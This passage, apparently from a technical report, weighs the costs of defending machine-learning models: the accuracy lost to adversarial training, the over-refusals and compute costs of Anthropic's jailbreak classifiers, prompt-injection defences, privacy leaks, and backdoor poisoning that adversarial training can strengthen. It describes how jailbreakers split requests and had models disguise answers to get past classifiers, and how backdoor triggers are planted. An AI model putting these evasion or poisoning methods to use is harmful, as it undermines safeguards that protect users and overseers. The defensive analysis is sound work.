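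Now the developer adds a second correct example, (1, 1, 0), with the answer 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 5). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is off by 1. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and average zero, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Adding the correct example then raises the average squared error from 4 to 11.

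Adversarial training also adds altered examples with correct labels, so it can increase the clean error in the same way. The problem should shrink as the training set grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. This seems to conflict with Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training pictures, especially of digits, and reduced it only when there were more. The two findings may describe different parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, against a weak attacker, the gap in clean error can first widen and then narrow as data increases.

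Robust self-training adds training data without more labelling by hand. The developer trains a standard model on the labelled pictures, uses it to label a large number of new ones, and then trains a robust model on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy for linear rules without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. The robust model is then at least as accurate on ordinary inputs as the standard one, and attacks do not increase its error.

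The method reduced the conflict for neural networks but did not remove it. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial, with robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

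The loss of clean accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. In the fairer comparison, where the standard model also uses the unlabelled pictures, the loss is 4.6 points.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. Raghunathan and colleagues let the attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. This may be because the rotated and shifted pictures are also useful extra training examples.

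### TRADES and its adjustable loss

Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that robust error has two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly but would misclassify after some allowed change. A model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy has a clean error of 6.4%, a boundary error of 18.32% and a robust error of 24.72%.

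Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{d\in D}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+d)\big)\Big].$$

The first term in TRADES penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs on an input and on its worst altered version. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$.) Adversarial training has only one term, which compares the output on the altered input with the correct label. The second term in TRADES does not use the label, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

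With $\beta=0$, TRADES is ordinary training. If $\beta$ is extremely large, the safest solution is a model that gives every input the same answer. No attack can change its output, but it is useless. The table shows results between these extremes for a fairly small network on CIFAR-10, again with 20-step PGD.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
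| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As $\beta$ increases, each additional point of accuracy under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.4 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 adds 4.6 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

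A larger network with $\beta=6$ reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under the same attack. It beat the small network on both measures at every $\beta$ setting from 3 upwards. A developer who uses a small network to measure how much accuracy is lost to robustness may therefore overestimate the loss.

### The gap in published models

Papers on robust models seldom state how accurate a comparable standard model would be. Bunzel supplied the missing figures for 186 robust models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard. The matched comparison in the table below pairs each robust model with a standard network of the same design, or of a related design if no figure was available for the same one. All gaps are averages in percentage points.

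| Test | Robust models | Gap to matched network | Gap, exact matches only | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity limit 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity limit 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |

The average loss of accuracy compared with matched networks ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. It is smallest for the mildest attack and largest on CIFAR-100, where the classifier has to distinguish 100 classes in very small images.

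Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. For example, Bunzel compares the very large WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8 because nobody had published a standard figure for the larger network. Using only exact matches narrows the range to between 4.0 and 14.0 points, but it also removes some robust models from the comparison. For CIFAR-100, only 10 of the 38 remain, so the smaller gap may partly reflect the different selection of models.

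Even an exact match does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data, which probably makes the gap look smaller. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original published scores for the standard networks, although better training recipes exist for them. A buyer who can get the improved versions would give up more accuracy by choosing a robust network than the table suggests.

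The gap to the best standard model instead measures how much clean accuracy a buyer free to choose any model gives up for robustness. On ImageNet this gap has narrowed. The robust models published in 2019 averaged 62.56% clean accuracy, against 87.54% for the best standard model, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%, against 91.00%. A few robust models lose almost no clean accuracy. The most robust one under the L2 limit has 95.51% clean accuracy, slightly above its approximate match, and 87.28% robust accuracy.

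### How common attacks must be

Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary street signs and rarely an altered one, so its designer may be tempted to choose the more accurate model and ignore robustness. Whether that is a mistake depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

Let $a$ be the share of inputs that are attacks. Let $g$ be the standard model's lead in clean accuracy and $h$ the robust model's lead in accuracy under attack. The standard model saves $g(1-a)$ errors per input on ordinary inputs and makes $ha$ more on attacks. The two models make equally many errors when

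$$a^*=\frac{g}{g+h}.$$

The model that Bunzel ranks first on CIFAR-10 has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Compared with a standard model that has 96% clean accuracy, the median for the matched networks, and 0% robust accuracy, it loses $g=2.4$ points of clean accuracy and gains $h=75.28$ points of robust accuracy. The two models make equally many errors when the share of inputs that are attacks, $a^*$, is about 3.1%. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the robust model makes about 658 errors and the standard one 496. If 5% are attacks, the robust model makes about 732 and the standard one 880.

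The best standard model in the comparison has 99.5% clean accuracy, which moves the break-even point to about 7.3%. Small errors in measuring robustness matter much less. The tailored attack described earlier reduces the robust model's accuracy to 73.10%, but this moves the two break-even points only to 3.2% and 7.5%.

So far every error has counted the same. If an error on an attacked input costs $c$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one, the break-even point becomes

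$$a^*=\frac{g}{g+ch}.$$

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Break-even against the 96% model | Break-even against the 99.5% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 44% |
| 1 | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.78% |
| 100 | 0.032% | 0.078% |

The relative cost usually matters more than the choice of standard model. Suppose the hypothetical bank, with 10 million card payments a month, uses a robust fraud detector that blocks an extra 0.3% of genuine payments but catches an extra 50% of the frauds designed to evade it. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank €5 and missing a fraud costs €500. The extra blocked payments then cost about €150,000 a month. If 0.1% of payments are evasive frauds, the robust detector stops 5,000 more of them and saves €2.5 million. If there are only 100 a month, it saves €25,000, which is less than the extra blocked payments cost, so it is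 not worth using. It breaks even at about 600 a month, or 0.006% of payments.

The same calculation can help choose $\beta$ in TRADES. If errors on clean and attacked inputs count equally, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces total errors when more than about 13.5% of inputs are attacks, while raising it from 4 to 5 does so only when more than 75% are.

These results depend on attackers behaving as they did in the test. If real attackers make changes outside the limit that fool both models equally often, $h$ is zero and no number of attacks justifies the robust model. If they use cruder methods that fool the standard model half the time and the robust one 15% of the time, $h$ is only 35 and the break-even point against the 96% model rises from 3.1% to 6.4%. The attack rate can also change with the model, because people repeat attacks that work, so a company that has seen few attacks on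 a robust model might see more on a standard one.

### Comparing options on several measures at once

A developer can discard some models before estimating attack rates and costs. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing models by Pareto efficiency. A model is Pareto efficient, or on the Pareto front, if no available alternative is better on one measure and at least as good on all the others. A developer can replace any model that is not on the front with one that does no worse at any attack rate or cost ratio.

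On RobustBench, the 2018 adversarially trained model is far from the Pareto front because the model by Bartoldson and colleagues easily beats it on both measures. Under AutoAttack, the Bartoldson model and its MeanSparse version are both on the front, since each leads on one measure. Under the tailored attack, the MeanSparse version is worse than the original on both measures and drops off the front, so the reliability of a Pareto comparison depends on the attacks used to measure robustness.

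Choosing among the models on the Pareto front requires knowing how harmful each kind of error is. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a new defence can't be called an improvement if it is better on one measure and worse on another. They recommend measuring all the relevant properties of a defence together, though they concede that this takes more resources.

Speed belongs in the comparison too. Adversarial training adds computation only during training, and the finished network classifies a picture as quickly as a standard network of the same design. Voting defences, such as the 500-model tool-calling system, need extra computation every time someone uses them. A small robust network that is less accurate than a larger one on both kinds of accuracy may still be on the Pareto front if it is the only one that runs fast enough on a phone.

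### What safeguards cost users of language models

A safeguard on a language model can refuse harmless requests as well as attacks, and it needs computing power for every conversation. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both effects for Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In this defence, one extra model checks what the user writes and another checks the answer as it appears. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, for instance, but permits high-school chemistry.

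The first version was hard to break. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a method that worked on all ten. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable.

Sharma and colleagues then used smaller checking models, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. This version of the safeguard cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. It also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

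That version covered only chemical weapons. With the wider set of forbidden topics used in the first version, the improved method refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so an average over all users understates the increase for chemists.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reduced the computation by checking conversations in two stages. A probe, a simple weighted sum of signals already inside the language model, screens every conversation with almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger model, which checks the answer together with the question. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged conversation is only sent to the larger model.

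The table compares this system with three others that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computation relative to older system (%) | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate checkers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
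| One checker that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Small checker, then large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then checker | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

If the older system adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run the language model, 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8%. This is consistent with Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports about 1% extra compute.

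Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% for their own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement, but 0.073% is the better baseline because the forbidden topics, thresholds and traffic all differed between the two studies.

The third system in the table Pareto-dominates the first two, since it is at least slightly better on every measure. Neither it nor the probe-based system dominates the other. The probe-based system uses much less computation, which is why Anthropic favoured it, but the third system refuses fewer ordinary requests.

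The robustness figures are much less certain than the computation figures. Attackers found one serious flaw in the probe-based system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and much effort, found methods that worked on all the questions against the third system.

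A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. If ten of those million requests are real attempts to get help with a weapon, then even if the safeguard catches all ten, the other 490 refusals affect harmless users. That many mistaken refusals may be acceptable when the harm could be a chemical attack, but might not be for a milder harm such as rude language. The break-even formula applies here too.

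A safeguard can also make a successful attack less useful to the attacker. To get past the older checkers, attackers split up their requests and made the model disguise its answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such methods on difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, but 49% and 32.3% with the two disguises. An attacker who gets a disguised answer is therefore more likely to get a wrong one, though the difference between the two methods suggests that better disguises are possible.

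Defences against prompt injection can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that some injections will succeed. A designer can divide the work between models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted content only through a narrow, well-defined interface. These restrictions can also stop the agent from following legitimate instructions in a colleague's email.

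Developers can measure this loss by running a benchmark such as AgentDojo without attacks, once with the defence and once without it. Suppose a defence lowers the share of completed tasks from 80% to 70% and the attack success rate from 30% to 1%. If a hijacked task does as much harm as 1,000 unfinished ones, the defence prevents more harm than it causes when more than about one task in 2,900 contains an attack. If a hijacked task is only as bad as an unfinished one, more than about a quarter of tasks must contain an attack for the defence to be worth using. An assistant that can transfer money and one that only suggests restaurants may therefore need different defences, even if they run on the same model.

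## Effects on privacy, fairness and explanation

Training a model to resist attacks affects privacy, fairness and how easily people can explain its answers. NIST lists all three among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Some defences improve one of them and harm another.

### Telling who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a successful attack reveals that the person was a patient there. Models are usually more confident about examples from their training set than about other examples, so the attacker can pick a threshold and guess "member" whenever the model's confidence in the right label exceeds it.

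Adversarial training can make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular example was in the training data. It trains a network to keep its prediction the same when a training example is changed slightly, which gives each training example more influence on the network. This stability carries over only partly to new examples, and the attacker can exploit the difference.

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences. Half the records in each test came from the training set, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They measured the attacker's advantage over chance as

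$$\text{advantage}=2\times(\text{accuracy}-0.5).$$

This equals the share of training records that the attacker flags minus the share of other records flagged by mistake. The table gives results in percentage points for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. In the third column, the attacker altered each picture with PGD before looking at the model's confidence.

| Training method | Advantage, unaltered pictures | Advantage, altered pictures | Training accuracy minus test accuracy, both under attack |
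|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 49.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| Adversarial training with a distance penalty instead of a limit | 34.3 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| TRADES | 22.4 | 34.2 | 29.6 |

The last column accounts for most of the leak in the adversarially trained network. An attacker who altered every picture and flagged those the network still got right would have a 49.5-point advantage without looking at confidence. A training method that closed this gap might leak less. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, say that nobody knows whether the conflict is fundamental or a fault of current methods.

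The TRADES row is a warning to testers. Anyone who tried only unaltered pictures would report an advantage of 22.4 points instead of 34.2.

An attacker with an advantage of 51 points can still be wrong about most of the people it identifies as members of the training set. Suppose it flags 75% of members and 24% of everyone else. If only one in 100 of the attacker's records belongs to a member, only about 3% of the flagged records do. But some records are much more exposed than others. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, argue that averages can hide this, and they give each record its own risk score. An attacker who flags only the records with the highest scores can be confident about those. An evaluator should report the average advantage, on both unaltered and altered inputs, and how many members an attacker can identify with very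 few false alarms.

### Rebuilding faces from a model

Two studies from 2026 found a similar conflict for a different kind of leak. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face classifier uses an image generator to search for a picture that the classifier assigns to a particular person. If the attack works, the picture looks like that person.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that three defences against this attack protected privacy by making the classifier less robust. Each percentage point of reduced leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on how large a change an attacker could make. To test whether this was the cause, they reversed adversarial training to make the network rely on patterns too faint for people to see. A separate classifier then recognised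 6.5% of the rebuilt faces, down from 84%, and the network became easier to fool with adversarial examples.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) extended the comparison to 13 ways of training a classifier. Under the test used in earlier research, adversarially trained models leaked far less than their robustness predicted. Much of the discrepancy came from the test, which used an attack with fixed settings and a standard network to evaluate the rebuilt faces. For one adversarially trained model, the standard network recognised 43.0% of the rebuilt faces, while an adversarially trained network recognised 90.1% of the same faces. Changing the attack's loss and step size raised the leakage of one privacy defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. With both corrections, robustness predicted leakage fairly well, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.74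 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.32 under the earlier test.

These results support the older finding that robust models can be less private, but only for face classifiers and for an attacker with full access to the model. They also don't replace a membership test, which measures whether an attacker can tell which pictures a model was trained on. Torp and colleagues trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. It labelled 99.6% of its training pictures correctly, but only 0.1% of new ones. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels could therefore have identified the training pictures almost perfectly, yet the attempts to reconstruct faces failed.

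### Differential privacy and poisoning

Strobel and Shokri point out that protecting against poisoning and protecting privacy both require that small changes to the training data have little effect on the model.

Differential privacy puts a number on that effect. Let $M$ be a training procedure that uses some randomness. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $T$ and $T'$ that differ by one added or removed example, and for any set of outcomes $B$,

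$$\Pr[M(T)\in B]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(T')\in B].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. A common, slightly weaker version of the guarantee adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side. Developers usually achieve the guarantee by capping how far any one example can move the weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

The definition covers one example. Applying it $k$ times covers $k$ poisoned examples and gives a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which is about 20 for $\varepsilon=1$ and $k=3$. Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a fraud detector that accepts a certain stolen-card payment. An attacker who adds three examples can raise that chance to at most about 20%, so the detector will probably still reject the payment. With four examples the limit is about 55%, so the bound no longer guarantees that the detector is more likely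 to reject the payment than accept it.

At $k=250$, roughly the number of documents used to plant a backdoor in language models, the factor is about $10^{108}$. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. Bringing the factor back down to 20 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.012, and the noise needed for that would probably ruin the model's accuracy.

An attack can fail even where the bound is useless, but the evidence here is discouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested differentially private training against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 75.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 70.7%. One attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 4.1%, but four attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The attackers poisoned 500 or 2,500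 of the 50,000 training images (1% or 5%). A supplier who quotes $\varepsilon$ as evidence of robustness to poisoning should also state how many poisoned examples the guarantee can usefully cover.

### Unequal errors

Robust training can also shift errors from one class to another. Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that adversarial training can widen the gap in accuracy between classes.

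A classifier sorts cases by a single score. Scores are normally distributed in both classes, with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5 in class A, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in class B. The classes are equally common, and an attacker can move any score by 0.5. The developer can set the threshold at −0.17, which minimises errors on ordinary cases, or at 0.12, which minimises errors under attack.

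| | Standard threshold | Robust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in class A, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Errors in class B, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Errors in class A, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Errors in class B, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |

The robust threshold lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, as the developer wanted, but it raises the error for class B both with and without an attack. The scores in class A lie close together, so moving the threshold away from them prevents many errors under attack in class A and adds fewer in class B. A group of people whose data vary more, such as customers with irregular spending, can also end up with more errors for this reason.

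Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimising for robustness can make a system less fair, but add that systems optimised only for accuracy also tend to do badly on fairness. A standard model is therefore not necessarily fairer than a robust one, and the size of the effect in a real system has to be measured.

Defences against poisoning can harm small groups more directly, because they limit the influence of rare examples, and people in a small group may look rare. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 records, 200 of them from a minority. If a filter discards the 100 most unusual records, and 60 of those belong to the minority, the minority loses 30% of its data and everyone else loses 0.4%. Splitting the data among many models that vote has a similar effect, because with 250 models, each gets less than one minority record on average.

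Strobel and Shokri describe experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which differentially private training also reduced accuracy most for smaller, disadvantaged groups. Their explanation is that models rely more on memorising individual examples to learn about a small group, and the noise added during training suppresses memorisation. Correcting the imbalance can reduce privacy. In an experiment on law school admissions by Chang and Shokri, forcing a model to treat groups more equally made it easier to tell which members of the disadvantaged group had been in the training data.

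To show how a defense affects different classes and relevant groups, evaluators should report clean and robust accuracy for each one, for both the defended and the undefended model. For decisions such as loans, it is also useful to compare how often the system rejects people in each group who deserved approval. Each group in the test set must be large enough to give a reliable estimate. With 100 people in a group and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way.

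### Readable gradients and harder explanations

Saliency maps are a common way to explain an image classifier's answer. They use the gradient to highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the answer. For standard networks, these maps often look like noise. Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), compared the maps of a standard and an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier and found that the adversarially trained one relied more on features that match human perception.

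The two-feature classifiers used earlier illustrate the reason. The gradient of $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ is $(3,-2)$, so an explanation has to mention both features. Adversarial training favoured $3x_1-1.3$, whose gradient, $(3,0)$, involves only the first. A standard network may use thousands of faint patterns in a photograph, and a robust one has to drop many of them. Smith and colleagues cite work by Srinivas and colleagues that ties readable gradients more precisely to robustness against changes that move an image away from anything resembling a real picture.

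Vassilev and colleagues, on the other hand, state that there are trade-offs between explainability and robustness. They give no example, and the titles of the two works they cite concern fairness and the privacy of health data, so the statement has little visible support. It may still be right, because "explainability" can mean explaining one answer, as a saliency map does, or making the whole model understandable, as an auditor may want. The second is feasible for a short list of rules but not for a large neural network. If robustness requires a larger network, as the TRADES results suggested, a robust model may have clearer saliency maps for single pictures but be harder to understand as a whole.

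A readable map can also be misleading. The robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested still disagreed with people about many pictures, so even if a map highlights the lion's face, the network may not sort lions as people do. A better test is to show people the explanations, ask them to predict what the model will do with new inputs, and compare their success with that of people who saw no explanation.

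Explanations can also leak private data. Strobel and Shokri report an attack on a network trained on Texas hospital records, in which the attacker used only the explanations to guess who was in the training set. Large values in an explanation suggest that a small change to the input would alter the answer, so the attacker can use them to judge how uncertain the model is. If a system will give explanations to its users, the attacker in a membership test should have them too.

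### When adversarial training helps a backdoor

A model that becomes better at resisting altered inputs can become worse at resisting poisoned data. Weng and colleagues put a small sticker in the corner of some training pictures from one class, with a poisoning rate of 5%, and left the labels unchanged. They trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same data. The attack succeeded if a network gave the poisoned class's label to a picture from another class with the sticker added.

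| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, standard (%) | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training (%) | Backdoor success, standard (%) | Backdoor success, adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 93.4 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 65.4 |

Every poisoned picture already had the right label, so a standard network could learn the class from the picture itself and often made little use of the sticker. Adversarial training reduces the network's use of faint patterns, but the sticker is too bold for small changes to erase and always appears with the same label, so it becomes one of the most dependable features available. A training method that comes with certificates had the same weakness, raising backdoor success on handwritten digits from 36.3% to 92.4%.

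The reviewers questioned whether "trade-off" was the right description, according to the review summary that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper. They thought the experiments mainly showed that robust models use different features and so more readily learn triggers that agree with the label. If so, the result should depend on the trigger and the kind of robustness, and later experiments suggest that it does.

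Gao and colleagues repeated the test with several forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Like Weng and colleagues, they found that a sticker backdoor succeeded more often as the L-infinity limit rose, and by 12/255 it worked every time. At 16/255 it almost stopped working, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. Adversarial training on pictures with slightly shifted pixels worked much better, reducing the sticker's success to 3.0% with 84.2% clean accuracy, probably because the shifts distort the sticker. This training did little against a backdoor that blends a faint image over the whole picture, but ordinary L-infinity training at 4/255 reduced that backdoor's success to 4.6%. Combining the two kinds of training reduced average success across seven attacks to 2.4%, with 81.6% clean accuracy.

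More recent results on whether adversarial training protects against backdoors are also mixed. In experiments in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training and at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation, and adversarial training did not reduce its success. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of the conflict between adversarial robustness and resistance to backdoors, and summarizes their general finding as being that models robust to certain attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

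A robustness score therefore doesn't show how a model will handle poisoned data. A developer who adopts adversarial training should repeat the poisoning trials with that training method, because results from the undefended model don't carry over. The trials should use several kinds of trigger, and at least one trial should leave the labels correct, since Weng and colleagues found the problem in that setting.

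Some researchers are working on guarantees that cover both the poisoned training data and the trigger added at test time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats random training and random noise on the input as parts of one differentially private procedure. This gives a single certificate for a stated number of changed training examples and a stated change to the input, which the paper demonstrates on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The limit on the input change matters in practice. A sticker of 3 by 3 pixels can change 27 numbers by up to 1 each, an L2 size of up to 5.2, while the largest radius in the ImageNet smoothing results was 3.

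## Deciding whether a system passes

Tests, certificates and measurements of side effects give an evaluator figures, but someone still has to decide whether those figures are good enough to put the system into use. EU law will soon require some developers to make and defend that decision.

### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and most of its requirements for developers concern "high-risk" systems. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), a system counts as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product, or if it poses a significant risk of harm in a listed area such as education, employment or law enforcement.

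The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires such systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who try to change what the system does. The developer must take technical measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

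The EU AI Act and the research literature use "robustness" differently. Nolte and colleagues conclude that in Article 15 "robustness" covers accidental causes, such as a new X-ray machine whose images look different, while "cybersecurity" covers deliberate attacks. The Act therefore treats what researchers call adversarial robustness mostly as cybersecurity, and a buyer worried about attacks should ask for the cybersecurity evidence. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines had counted resistance to attack as part of "technical robustness". The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act, but one of the introductory recitals kept the old usage.

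### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 sets no minimum score. Nolte and colleagues find some guidance elsewhere in the Act. The developer must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against one another, reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, and record any trade-offs in the technical documentation. Technical standards may specify how to measure accuracy and robustness, but Nolte and colleagues expect that the developer will still have to choose the balance between them.

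They read "where appropriate" as requiring a separate judgement about each part of the system, including the training data, the pre-trained components and the inputs, so a developer who does nothing about poisoning would need a reason. They also infer a slightly lower standard for attacks than for accidents, because paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" and paragraph 5 requires only that they be resilient. They attribute this difference to developers having less control over attackers than over their own errors. This is a plausible reading of the wording, but no court has had to rule on it because the duties do not apply yet.

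### Dates and missing standards

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk as products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

The regulation lets a company that sold a type of system before the relevant date keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the company significantly changes the design. For high-risk products, the Commission can limit parts of Article 15 where another safety law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. Systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if they meet that Act's essential requirements.

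One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, but not those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision among those in development.

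CEN-CENELEC's draft on cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is the most relevant to poisoning and test-time attacks. It has sections on testing for poisoning, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, acceptance criteria and events that should trigger a new test. It acknowledges that no developer can eliminate every risk, and if a technique is not reasonably attainable, it allows the developer to use another measure and justify the choice in the documentation. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude the repainted digits that defeated a robust classifier. Its broader term "model evasion" covers them, so an evaluator should also test larger changes.

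Public consultation on the draft ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026 in Lithuania, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a page from the country's standards body. To save time, an AI standard can now skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments are then held for the next version, so the first version may contain faults reviewers have already pointed out. The process has also been criticised for secrecy, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness on 27 November.

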